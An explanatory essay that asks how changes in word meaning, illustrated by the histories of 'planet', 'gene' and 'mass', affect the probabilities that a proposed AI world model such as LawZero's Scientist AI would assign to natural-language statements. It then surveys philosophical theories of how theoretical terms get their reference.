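# Conceptual change and semantic drift: which meaning should an AI world model's answers follow?

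## What must be fixed before a question to a world model has an answer?

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how the world works and lets the system predict things it has not observed. Some researchers want to build world models that people can question in ordinary language. The user submits a statement, such as "this drug lowers the risk of stroke", and the system returns the probability that it is true. A query here means the statement together with any context the user supplies.

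The probability makes sense only if the statement has a settled meaning, and many words do not keep one meaning for long. Astronomers, biologists, physicists and doctors have changed what they mean by "planet", "gene", "mass" and "hypertension", and some of these words are still changing. Linguists call a gradual, unplanned change in a word's meaning semantic drift. Conceptual change is a change in how a field sorts or understands its subject, whether or not it keeps the same word. Either can make the same sentence true in one period's sense and false in another's. A system that gives the sentence a probability will follow some meaning, even if its designers never chose one.

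### The Scientist AI

One proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that answers questions. They want a system that predicts without goals and could check the actions of other AI systems for harm. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

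Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the design a mathematical form. They start from a collection of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, and assume that each describes "a determinate property of the world". Each statement has a corresponding statement-variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, but "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" do not, because neither asserts a property that the world either has or lacks. Adding context can often make an invalid statement valid. For example, it is either true or false that a particular person prefers red to other colours.

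In a classical probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from observed examples, as Bengio (2025) explained in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The Scientist AI unusually uses a piece of text to describe what a variable stands for. Users can therefore ask about properties of the world that nobody has ever observed, provided that they can put them into words, but the meaning then depends entirely on those words.

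The training data need the same care, because much of what people write is false or doubtful. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which means rewriting the data to attribute claims to their sources. In an example from *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and time, without implying that the source was right. Ordinary text goes into the data as communication acts by default.

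Users mostly want to know the facts behind the communication acts. Whenever a record reports that somebody asserted a claim, the training procedure must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. Whether the claim is true is a latent variable, which the system does not observe and has to infer. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if many people said the Earth is flat, the system need not conclude that it is, because a shared false belief explains their words better and fits everything else known about the planet.

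The answer to a query is a Bayesian posterior probability. The designers start with a prior, P₀, a spread of probability over possible causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. They then condition it on the dataset Dₙ, which contains n records. For a statement y in a context x, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y = 1 | x = 1, Dₙ).

Nobody can compute this number exactly for a model of such size, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate it.

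The formula has a place for the evidence and a place for the context, but no separate place for the sense of the words in y, which must already be fixed for "y = 1" to mean anything. The records don't automatically supply that sense either. Every communication act carries a date, so we can tell when its author used the words. The definition of a factual observation requires no date for its wording, and users who want to know about the world, rather than what people say about it, put their queries in the factual form.

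### Two premises about meaning

Bengio and colleagues rely on two ideas to connect a statement-variable to what people mean by the statement. The first, which they call semantic anchoring (Remark 4.7), is that a factual variable gets its meaning from all the observations it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, logical consequences, contradictions and claims by many authors at many times. Because the same string of words names the variable and appears as the content of people's claims, they expect the shortest overall description of the data to use one shared representation for both.

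The argument is that a variable with the wrong meaning would make the model more complex. Suppose that the variable named "the lake is frozen" had come to track whether people say that the lake is frozen. It would fit the newspaper reports well enough, but it would fit the thermometer readings worse and break the link between a frozen lake and boats that cannot cross. The model would need extra machinery to correct each failure, which the training objective penalises. The argument assumes that the sentence meant much the same thing in all the records that support it, and this is less certain when the meanings of words change.

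Bengio and colleagues define semantic coverage (Definition 4.5) for cases where the meaning remains unclear. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it keeps the intended reading open and confidently rules it out only when the data logically exclude it. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the probability. When a variable is weakly anchored, they want the system to give an uncertain answer or none.

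Neither idea is a proven result. The definition only names a property, and Bengio and colleagues separately assume (Assumption 4.11) that the trained Predictor will have it for the statements of interest, given enough contextualized data and computation. They cite existing language models' command of language as support, but grant that this does not guarantee that a variable stands for the intended thing. They call these assumptions "modeling and engineering premises" and ask developers to test them in any concrete system. They suggest comparing a claim in factual form with the same claim as a communication act, checking that answers survive paraphrase and translation, checking entailments and contradictions, and trying factual queries in fields where the training data held mostly communication acts. None of their examples compares the same sentence from two periods, though such a pair would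 be easy to add.

Their paper also uses the phrase "semantic drift", but there it means that a variable inside the model comes to stand for something other than its wording suggests. Bengio said in his talk that he could not completely rule this out, and proposed checking the variables against how an ordinary language model interprets the same text. Historical drift is a different problem. A Predictor could match present usage perfectly and still misread a book from 1950, because usage has changed since then.

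### Term, intension, extension and reference

Philosophers of language distinguish a term from its extension, intension and reference. Take the term "gold". Its extension is the set of things it applies to, which is every nugget, ingot and grain of gold. Its intension is the rule that determines what it applies to in any possible situation. For modern chemists, that rule is roughly "whatever consists of atoms with 79 protons". Its reference is what it picks out in the world, in this case a kind of metal, the chemical element.

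Two expressions can have the same extension but different intensions. Gold is the most malleable metal, so "gold" and "the most malleable metal" apply to the same stuff. Their intensions differ because, in a world with a more malleable metal, "the most malleable metal" would apply to that metal and "gold" would not.

The truth of a sentence depends on both the intension of its words and the facts. "This ring is gold" is true if the ring meets the condition set by the intension of "gold". When physicists make a few new atoms of gold in an accelerator, the extension grows, while the intension and the reference stay the same. If goldsmiths instead began to use the word only for metal at least 99.9 per cent pure, an 18-carat ring would drop out of the extension even though the ring had not changed. Lists of the things people called gold in two different years would differ in both cases, but the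 lists alone would not show whether the intension or the facts had changed.

### Why an answer may differ between 1950 and 2026

A well-informed and honest source in 1950 and a world model in 2026 may give different answers about whether the same sentence is true because the world has changed. For example, "A person has walked on the Moon" was false in 1950 and has been true since 1969. The words kept their meaning, and both answers were right when given.

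Sometimes only the evidence has changed. "The far side of the Moon has far fewer dark plains than the near side" was as true in 1950 as it is now, but nobody had seen the far side until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. A careful source would have given the sentence a middling probability in 1950 and would give it a probability close to 1 today.

A change of meaning can look the same from outside. In traditional British usage a billion was a million million, but in 1974 the British government adopted the American billion, a thousand million, for its official figures. The Earth is about 4.5 thousand million years old. The sentence "The Earth is more than a billion years old" is therefore false in the older British sense and true in the present one, although the Earth's age and what geologists know about it are the same in both cases.

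The truth of other sentences has always depended on when they are said. "Queen Victoria died less than a hundred years ago" was true in 1950 and is false in 2026, since she died in 1901. The facts of her death and the meaning of "ago" haven't changed, but "ago" is measured back from the moment of speaking.

These causes need different treatment. A date in the statement, as in the example about rain in Montreal, accounts for changes in the world and for words like "ago". The dataset Dₙ fixes the evidence, so two answers from different datasets can differ without either being a mistake. A date does much less for a change of meaning. In "Pluto was a planet in 1950", the year may refer either to the state of Pluto in 1950, which was much the same as today, or to how people used "planet" then.

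Several causes often act together. If the recorded share of adults with hypertension rises over some decades, their blood pressure may have gone up, doctors may have measured more people, or medical bodies may have lowered the threshold at which the word applies. The figures alone are not enough to separate these causes.

### Original, current and reformed readings

Once a word's meaning has changed, a sentence that contains it has at least two readings, and often a third. The original reading uses the meaning the word had when someone wrote the text or made the claim. The current reading uses the meaning it has when someone asks the question. A reformed reading uses a meaning that someone has proposed to replace the current one because it would serve some purpose better.

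The sentence "Pluto is a planet" illustrates all three. Astronomers in 1950 counted nine planets, including Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that Pluto does not meet. Some planetary scientists have since argued for defining planets by physical make-up alone. Their definition would count any body massive enough for its own gravity to make it round but too small ever to have undergone nuclear fusion, as stars do. The Moon is a useful second example.

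| Reading | What "planet" applies to | "Pluto is a planet" | "The Moon is a planet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a text of 1950) | The nine major bodies that astronomers then listed as circling the Sun | True | False |
| Current (a query in 2026) | In the solar system, a round body that orbits the Sun and has cleared other material from the region of its orbit | False | False |
| Reformed (one proposal) | A body that gravity has made round and that has never undergone fusion | True | True |

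The original and reformed readings of "planet" agree about Pluto but disagree about the Moon, so two people can give the same answer about Pluto while meaning different things by "planet". The reformed reading also depends on who proposes the reform. A proposal that kept the cleared-orbit requirement and made it more exact could leave Pluto out.

For a fresh query, the original and current readings are the same because the user writes the text when asking. They can differ when the text is older than the question, as can happen with the system's own safety rules. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, people specify a harmful event in ordinary language, and the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of that event too much. Such a rule may still be in force many years after designers write it, when some of its words have changed meaning.

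Semantic coverage requires the Predictor to consider every plausible reading, but it does not determine which one is intended. The definition refers to "the intended reading", and Bengio and colleagues do not specify whether that means the reading intended by the person asking, the author of an older text or the designers. One natural way to account for the different readings is a weighted average, in which the probability of the sentence is the sum, over the readings, of the probability that the reading is the intended one times the probability that the sentence is true on that reading. Suppose that a Predictor gives weights of 0.2 to the original reading of "Pluto is a planet", 0.7 to the current one and 0.1 to the reformed one in the table, and treats the astronomy as certain. It will return 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. Better weather observations would change a 0.3 forecast of rain,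 but no new measurement of Pluto would change this 0.3. The user could settle the question by specifying which sense of "planet" was meant.

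## How have the meanings of "planet", "gene" and "mass" changed?

A user who wants to specify a sense of "planet" needs to know which senses exist. The 1950, 2026 and reformed readings follow many earlier ones, and astronomers still argue about when some of the earlier changes happened. "Gene" and "mass" have also changed, for different reasons.

### Planet

Ancient Greek astronomers used *planētēs*, "wanderer", for the seven lights that move against the fixed stars: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, so the Earth became a planet and the Sun stopped being one. According to Lecavelier des Etangs and Lissauer (2022), in *The IAU Working Definition of an Exoplanet*, the Moon stopped being a planet at the same time. In their view, "planet" has always described a motion, first across the sky and then around the Sun.

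Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, dispute this history. They spent five years studying astronomical works in Latin, English, French, German and Spanish, and concluded that scientists counted moons as planets until the 1920s. When Galileo found four moons of Jupiter in 1610, he announced them as planets. Kepler called bodies that circle only the Sun "primary planets" and their moons "secondary planets", and an astronomy manual of 1870 still defined both as kinds of planet. Grouping moons with planets helped Galileo's case for Copernicus, because he saw that the Moon had a landscape like the Earth's and could argue that the other planets must be changeable worlds too.

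According to Metzger and colleagues, the narrower meaning of "planet" came from outside astronomy. Almanacs printed short lists of planets for astrology, and preachers cited the regular orbits as evidence of design. Most astronomy books by non-astronomers stopped calling moons planets after about 1857. Professional astronomers followed in the 1920s, when few of them were studying planets. After about 1910, the number of publications a year that mentioned satellites fell from 157 to 62. Metzger and colleagues found no scientific argument for the change. The phrase "secondary planet" had been falling out of use for two centuries, apparently because "satellite" was shorter.

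The quotations leave little doubt that many astronomers called moons planets, but they don't establish that astronomers always included moons when they wrote "planet". Metzger and colleagues quote a writer of 1767 who said that "Planets without any distinction" meant the primary ones. They reply that other writers used "planet" alone for moons too. The word probably had both a broad and a narrow sense for a long time, and astronomers stopped using the broad one in the 1920s. Metzger and colleagues' explanation of why they stopped needs more caution, since several of the group, including the planetary scientist Alan Stern, want moons to count as planets again.

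A similar dispute concerns asteroids. The discovery of Ceres in 1801, and then of three more small bodies between Mars and Jupiter, brought the usual count of planets to eleven. In the standard history, astronomers reclassified these bodies around 1850, after finding many more like them. Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, found instead that astronomers went on calling asteroids planets for another century. In 1951 the magazine *Science News-Letter* reported that thousands of known planets circled the Sun and that nine of them were the chief ones. The usage collapsed within about ten years, after research showed how different asteroids were from the large planets. The study's main measure is how often papers used "minor planet" or "small planet" rather than "asteroid", which is imperfect because astronomers still use "minor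 planet" for bodies they do not count as planets. Even so, "planet" had two senses in 1950, and only the narrower one gave a count of nine.

Pluto had joined the nine in 1930. In 2005 astronomers found Eris, a more distant body with about 25 per cent more mass, and leaders of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) believed that they could not name it until they had decided whether it was a planet. A committee drafted a definition that favoured physical make-up. Astronomers who study orbits objected, and within about four days they wrote another during the union's assembly in Prague. On 24 August 2006, with only about 400 members present to vote, the assembly adopted three conditions. A planet is a celestial body that

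- (a) orbits the Sun,
- (b) has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
- (c) has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails (c) because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. Metzger and colleagues point out that a footnote to the definition also lists the eight planets by name. The resolution therefore defines "planet" both by conditions (an intension) and by a list of members (an extension). If astronomers found a ninth body that met all three conditions, it would qualify as a planet under the conditions but would be missing from the list.

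Stern and others prefer a geophysical definition, under which both Pluto and the Moon are planets. Pearson (2026) reports in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* that this definition would give the solar system more than 100 planets. Stern objects that condition (c) makes a body's status depend on where it is. He says the Earth would stop being a planet if it were in the outer solar system.

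A formula makes it possible to check Stern's example. No planet ever clears its orbit completely, as *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) acknowledged, so Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, ask whether a body could clear its zone within 10 billion years. They divide its mass by the smallest mass that could do so at that distance from the Sun:

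Π = 807 × m / a^(9/8)

Here m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its average distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance. A body qualifies if Π is greater than 1. The Earth scores 807 where it is and would score about 13 at Pluto's distance, so Stern's example works only if the Earth were nearly ten times as far out as Pluto. Mercury is a better example because it scores about 130 in its present orbit but would score only 0.7 in Pluto's. Pluto itself scores about 0.03.

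Margot and colleagues also reject the view that moons are planets. They used an algorithm to group the 35 most massive bodies in the solar system, apart from the Sun, by orbit size. It separated the moons from the bodies that orbit the Sun. They add that the distinction matters to science, because Io would have no volcanic activity if it did not orbit Jupiter. The sorting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm used only orbit size and moons have much smaller orbits than planets. Sorting by surface geology might have put the Moon with Mercury. Their objection also concerns how astronomers should classify moons now, not what earlier astronomers meant by "planet".

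Condition (a) mentions only the Sun, although astronomers have found about 6,000 planets around other stars. Lecavelier des Etangs and Lissauer take this to mean that the definition applies only in the solar system, not that bodies orbiting other stars aren't planets. In 2018 the IAU commission they led adopted a working definition for exoplanets, which are planets outside the solar system. An exoplanet must orbit a star, the remnant of a star or a brown dwarf (a body between a planet and a star in mass). It must have less than about 13 times Jupiter's mass and less than about a twenty-fifth of the mass of the body it orbits, and it must be able to clear its orbit.

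Worlds that have escaped from their stars and drift alone fit neither definition. *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (Mann, 2026) describes another body that is hard to classify, which astronomers reported in July 2026. It is almost as large as Jupiter and orbits a brown dwarf every 171 days, and the brown dwarf orbits the star CD-35 2722. One of the discoverers polled just over 100 astronomers at a conference. About 60 per cent preferred the new word "exosatellite", 20 per cent called the body a planet and 5 per cent called it a moon.

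NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, revived the argument about Pluto on 28 April 2026, when he told a Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp of make Pluto a planet again". According to Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet*, he said that NASA was preparing scientific papers to reopen the question. Mike Brown, who led the team that found Eris, told Pearson that nobody had talked about the geophysical definition until Pluto lost its status. That is hard to reconcile with the first draft of the IAU committee's 2006 definition. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, opposes Pluto's return for a different reason, arguing that natural categories should take account of how things came to be.

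Isaacman has no power to change the IAU's definition. Margot and colleagues have proposed to the union a simpler definition with numerical limits. It would require a mass above 10²³ kilograms, nearly eight times Pluto's, according to UBC Science's *What exactly is a planet?* The union declined to take up the proposal at its 2024 assembly, and the next assembly is in Rome in 2027.

### Gene

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever in an organism's reproductive cells specifies an inherited characteristic. *Queer Genes* quotes him calling the word "completely free from any hypothesis". A breeder could infer a gene for flower colour by crossing pea plants and counting the offspring with white flowers, without knowing what the gene was made of.

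Starting in 1910, the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan showed that genes sit on chromosomes. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* recounts how geneticists also found that they could map genes along a line using only statistics of inheritance. If offspring nearly always inherit two characteristics together, the genes for them are probably close together. "Gene" now meant a place on a chromosome, which many geneticists pictured as a bead on a string. They expected the same bead to be the unit of function, which does one job; the unit of mutation, which changes as a whole; and the unit of recombination, which stays whole when paired chromosomes swap segments.

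The American biologist Seymour Benzer showed between 1955 and 1959 that these units differ. He worked with T4, a virus that infects bacteria, using mutants that could not grow in one strain of bacterium. He infected a bacterium of that strain with two mutants at once. If the viruses grew, each mutant was supplying what the other lacked, so their damage lay in different units of function; otherwise, it lay in the same unit. Benzer then took pairs with damage in the same unit, grew them in another strain where they could multiply and exchange DNA, and searched their offspring for normal viruses. He found some, occasionally only a few in ten thousand, so the mutants must have exchanged DNA within a single unit of function.

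Benzer named the unit of function the cistron, the unit of mutation the muton and the unit of recombination the recon. A cistron turned out to contain hundreds of sites where a mutation could occur. *Non Coding RNAs and Viruses in the Framework of the Phylogeny* contrasts this with the earlier concept of the gene, which geneticists had thought recombination could not divide. The sentence "Recombination cannot divide a gene" is false if "gene" means a cistron and true by definition if it means a recon.

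Biologists mostly kept "gene" for the unit of function. By then they knew that genes consist of DNA, and by the mid-1960s they had worked out the code by which DNA specifies proteins, so a gene became a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes how the meaning narrowed further. In the 1970s and 1980s the working definition was an open reading frame, a run of DNA that a cell could translate into protein without reaching a stop signal. By the 1990s a gene was, for most practical purposes, an entry in a database.

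ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, complicated this picture. *DNA methylation* reports that ENCODE and related projects found that cells copy a great deal of DNA outside the known genes into RNA, that most genes yield several products because cells splice their RNA in different ways, and that the sequences that control a gene may be scattered. *Beyond the Gene* recounts that 25 researchers debated for two days in 2006 before agreeing to define a gene as a locatable region of the genome that corresponds to a unit of inheritance and is associated with regulatory, transcribed or other functional regions. A year later, Mark Gerstein and other ENCODE researchers proposed a definition that left out the regulatory regions, in which a gene is a union of DNA sequences that together encode a set of overlapping protein or RNA products.

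The number of human genes depends on how "gene" is defined, though changes in definition do not explain every change in the count. *Pseudogene-derived lncRNAs* gives an estimate of 64,000 to 71,000 protein-coding genes from 1994 and one of 26,500 to 38,600 from 2001. Both use the same definition, and the number fell because researchers had moved from partial sequences to almost the whole genome. An estimate of 120,000 from 2000 is not directly comparable because it covers genes that cells actively transcribe.

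Recent releases of GENCODE, the gene catalogue that grew out of ENCODE, list about 20,000 protein-coding genes and more than 30,000 genes for long RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. The claim "Humans have more than 30,000 genes" is false if only protein-coding genes count and true if both kinds do. *Early in life effects and heredity* notes that population geneticists still use another, statistical concept of the gene, which concerns how far offspring resemble their parents.

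### Mass

In 1687 Isaac Newton defined mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which he measured as the product of its density and volume. In his physics, mass determines how strongly a body resists acceleration and how strongly gravity pulls on it. Every observer finds the same mass for a given body, and the masses of its parts add up to the mass of the whole.

Around 1900 physicists found that very fast electrons were harder to deflect than Newton's laws predicted. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, which he published in 1905, explained why. At high speeds Newton's momentum, mass times velocity, is not conserved in collisions for all observers. The quantity that is conserved is

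p = γmv, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here v is the body's speed, c is the speed of light and m is the rest mass, the mass that an observer moving with the body would measure. Some physicists called the product γm the relativistic mass, which let them keep Newton's rule that momentum is mass times velocity. Others used "mass" for m alone and treated γ as part of the new law of motion.

For a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25. Its relativistic mass is therefore 1.25 kg, while its rest mass remains 1 kg. Both descriptions give the same momentum, 0.75 kg times the speed of light, whereas Newton's formula gives 0.6 kg times the speed of light.

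Now suppose two such bodies fly towards each other, each at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their separate rest masses add up to 2 kg, and their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg. The rest mass of the pair as a single system is also 2.5 kg, because the energy of motion inside a system contributes to its rest mass.

| | Newton's mass | Relativistic mass | Rest mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body at 0.6 of light speed | 1 kg | 1.25 kg | 1 kg |
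| Same for every observer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do the parts add up to the whole? | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

Neither rest mass nor relativistic mass has all the properties of Newton's mass. Relativistic mass measures a moving body's resistance to force only when the force is perpendicular to its motion. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of light speed responds to a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kg, its relativistic mass, but to a push along its path as if its mass were 1.95 kg, which is γ³ times its rest mass.

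For much of the twentieth century, textbooks taught that a body's mass increases with its speed. Einstein advised against this usage in a 1948 letter, and most physicists now mean rest mass when they say "mass". The sentence "A body's mass increases with its speed" is therefore false in Newton's sense, true as many 1950s textbooks used the word, and false in the usual sense today. Relativity refuted Newton's theory, but physicists later switched from relativistic mass to rest mass because they preferred that way of writing the same equations, not because of an experiment. Philosophers still disagree about whether Newton's "mass" referred to either quantity.

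### A vote, a split and a replacement

The 2006 vote changed the definition of "planet" on a known day, though nothing about Pluto changed. The date of a text is therefore a good first clue to what its author meant by the word. It isn't conclusive, because people can ignore a vote. Pearson cites research finding that planetary scientists were still not using the new definition 12 years later. The reclassification of moons and asteroids has no such date, because there was no vote.

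Discoveries separated things that biologists had expected to coincide in a "gene", and different researchers kept the word for different parts. The date of a text is therefore less helpful for working out which meaning a writer intends. Two biologists writing in the same month can give different numbers of human genes while agreeing on the molecular facts, so a reader has to find out what each of them counted.

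Physicists replaced the theory that gave "mass" its meaning. Adding a definition to an old sentence may not recover what its author meant, because no modern quantity plays every role that mass played in Newton's theory. Ordinary measurements of mass from before 1905 are still as accurate as they were, because relativistic effects are tiny at everyday speeds. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the Lorentz factor γ exceeds 1 by less than one part in a trillion.

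## Does a term keep its reference when the theory behind it is replaced?

Chemists in the 1770s wrote about phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things give off. Modern chemists say there is no such substance. Relativity has replaced Newton's theory too, but physicists do not say that mass doesn't exist. Most old sentences can be true only if their words refer to something, so a world model that has to judge them needs an account of how a theoretical term gets its reference. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, which imply different verdicts on the same sentences.

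### Reference by description

Descriptivists hold that a theoretical term refers to whatever fits the description its theory gives. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier argued that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path. For descriptivists, "Neptune" refers to whichever planet was pulling Uranus off that path.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned the idea into a general method. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, its postulate. Some of the terms in it are new, and the rest are words that people already understood. Put a variable in place of each new term to get a formula:

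T[x₁, x₂, …, xₙ]

A realization of the theory is an ordered list of things that makes the formula true. If the theory has exactly one realization, each new term names the thing at the matching place on the list. If it has none, the new terms name nothing. Lewis says they also name nothing if there are several realizations, because any choice among them would be arbitrary.

Lewis adapted the method from Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. The Ramsey sentence, ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ], asserts only that the theory has a realization. The Carnap sentence adds that if the theory has any realization, then the things its new terms name together realize it. The two sentences together are equivalent to the postulate, so they separate what the theory claims about the world from what it contributes to the meaning of its terms. But the Carnap sentence leaves open what the terms name if the theory has no realization.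 Lewis thought this too cautious, since we don't hesitate to say there is no such thing as phlogiston.

Taken strictly, Lewis's rule would leave the terms of almost every past theory without reference. Le Verrier calculated that Neptune's average distance from the Sun was about 36 times the Earth's, but the true figure is about 30. If his figure is part of the postulate, nothing fits the postulate and "Neptune" names nothing. Lewis therefore lets terms name a near-realization of the theory, which is whatever fits a slightly weaker version of it, perhaps one without the distance figure. He thought nothing comes close to fitting the phlogiston theory.

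The reference of "mass" is harder to settle. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass fits the first claim and rest mass fits the second, but no quantity fits both. If we weaken Newton's theory enough for one of these quantities to satisfy it, the other does too. Under Lewis's rule for theories with several realizations, "mass" then refers to nothing. However, Lewis mentions only unique near-realizations, so he doesn't discuss a case like this, where there are two.

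How close the fit must be also depends on which parts of a theory define its terms. Some philosophers have argued, for example, that there are no beliefs if the mind contains no inner states with the causal structure that everyday psychology assumes. This follows only if that assumption is part of the definition of "belief", and Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, concludes that there is no definite answer to whether the argument succeeds.

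Friedman, in *Simultaneity in Newtonian Mechanics and Special Relativity*, raises a different difficulty. In Newton's physics, two events are either simultaneous for everyone or for no one, and according to relativity no such relation exists. If "simultaneous" refers to nothing, no sentence in which Newtonians used it is true or false, not even a correct report about two events in one laboratory. A descriptivist could read the whole theory as claiming that some such relation exists. That makes the theory false, as it should be, but doesn't settle whether the laboratory report is true. If the descriptivist instead reads each sentence separately, as claiming that some relation fits it, too many sentences are true. "Events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all" would mean only that some relation holds for all observers if it holds for one, and many relations meet that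 condition.

### Incommensurable theories

In 1962 many philosophers of science believed that we can deduce a successful old theory from its replacement, which requires the words to mean the same in both. That year the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued separately that rival theories may not share meanings. They called such theories incommensurable, a word from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure.

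Physicists derive equations that look like Newton's from relativity by assuming low speeds. Kuhn replied that the symbols in these equations still stand for Einstein's quantities. Norton quotes him in *Meaning spaces*: "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy." Kuhn argued that physicists have not derived Newton's theory unless they also redefine the symbols.

Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, finds three claims about meaning in Feyerabend's early work: incommensurable theories contradict each other, their terms differ in meaning, and the statements of one are largely logically independent of those of the other. These claims are inconsistent, because if "mass varies with speed" and "mass does not vary with speed" are about unrelated quantities, both can be true and neither theory contradicts the other. Ryan argues that Feyerabend has to weaken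 the claim of independence because the rest of his case depends on the theories contradicting each other.

Kuhn later gave a more detailed argument in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, based on how students learn a theory's vocabulary. He points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from laws that contain them, rather than one at a time from definitions. One student may learn what mass is from Newton's second law, by measuring how much a known force accelerates a body, and later learn the law of gravity as a discovery. Another may learn what mass is from the law of gravity and then discover the second law by experiment. The two students will agree about every ordinary case.

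Suppose astronomers then find that the Moon's orbit does not match the theory. The first student can consider changing the law of gravity, but cannot give up the second law without changing what "mass" means. The reverse is true for the second student. If both laws have to change, physicists cannot describe the result coherently in Newton's vocabulary and have to relate the words to nature in new ways. Kuhn concluded that no translation manual could replace every old sentence with a modern one of the same truth value. A historian can still learn the old vocabulary, as one learns a foreign language, but must keep it apart from the modern one.

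This argument relies on a limited form of meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on very many of the beliefs in which it figures. It also proves less than it may seem to, because Kuhn himself describes in modern terms what chemists of 1750 called water: H₂O molecules packed closely together and moving rapidly. His description may not capture everything that "water" meant to them, but it applies to almost the same samples, and that is enough to determine whether many of their sentences were true.

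### Reference by causal contact

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to a thing while describing it wrongly. If someone's only belief about Columbus is that he was the first person to realise the Earth is round, they have a false belief about Columbus, not a true belief about some ancient Greek. In Kripke's account, somebody gives a person a name, others pick it up, and each speaker's use refers to that person because a chain of earlier uses leads back to the naming.

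In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) extended the account to words such as "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water", but the first would have been referring to H₂O and the second to XYZ.

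Putnam argued that people teach the word "water" by pointing to a sample, and that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Finding out what makes something the same liquid may take centuries of research. If XYZ had turned up on Earth in 1750, people would have mistakenly called it water, and later chemists would have corrected them without changing what the word referred to. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could.

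If this proposal is right, theories can disagree about the same thing even when their terms differ in meaning. Raatikainen notes that some philosophers welcomed it and that many philosophers of science have criticised it. Friedman uses it to argue that Newtonian sentences about simultaneity describe a real relation. To identify that relation, Friedman asks which one Newtonians were measuring with their clocks, which one produced the effects they explained, and which one gives their statements sensible truth values. The answer is simultaneity relative to the frame of reference supplied by the context. On this reading, a laboratory report is true, but the claim that events simultaneous in one frame are simultaneous in all frames is false.

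A false claim that two events are simultaneous can still be nearly true. If two events 1,000 kilometres apart along a railway are simultaneous for someone on the platform, they are about a billionth of a second apart for a passenger travelling at 100 metres per second. Friedman says that "simultaneous" has no reference when nothing in the context supplies a frame.

Kuhn objected that Putnam's Twin Earth conflicts with chemistry, because a compound as complex as XYZ would be too heavy to evaporate as water does. He argued that travellers who found XYZ should report that chemical theory was badly wrong, not that a word had another meaning. This objection does little to weaken Putnam's argument, because his example of elms and beeches doesn't depend on impossible chemistry. Kuhn's objection about ice and steam is stronger.

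### The qua problem and mixed theories

H₂O includes ice and steam as well as liquid water. According to Kuhn, chemists in 1750 still treated solids, liquids and gases as different species, and being liquid was essential to water. "Ice is water" was true in 1750 if "water" named H₂O in any state, and false if it named only the liquid. Pointing at a lake does not settle which of these "water" named, because the lake is a sample of both.

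The qua problem, named from the Latin for "as", is that every sample belongs to many kinds, and causal contact with a sample does not alone determine which of those kinds a speaker named. For example, the original samples of "planet" included the Sun and the Moon. Kuhn thought that the causal theory comes close to working for "gold" and many other everyday words, including "water" in its ordinary use, but that virtually all the referring terms of the sciences have been through larger changes. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* takes a middle view of his dispute with Putnam, accepting that such terms can change their reference but finding no conclusive proof that they do so when theories change.

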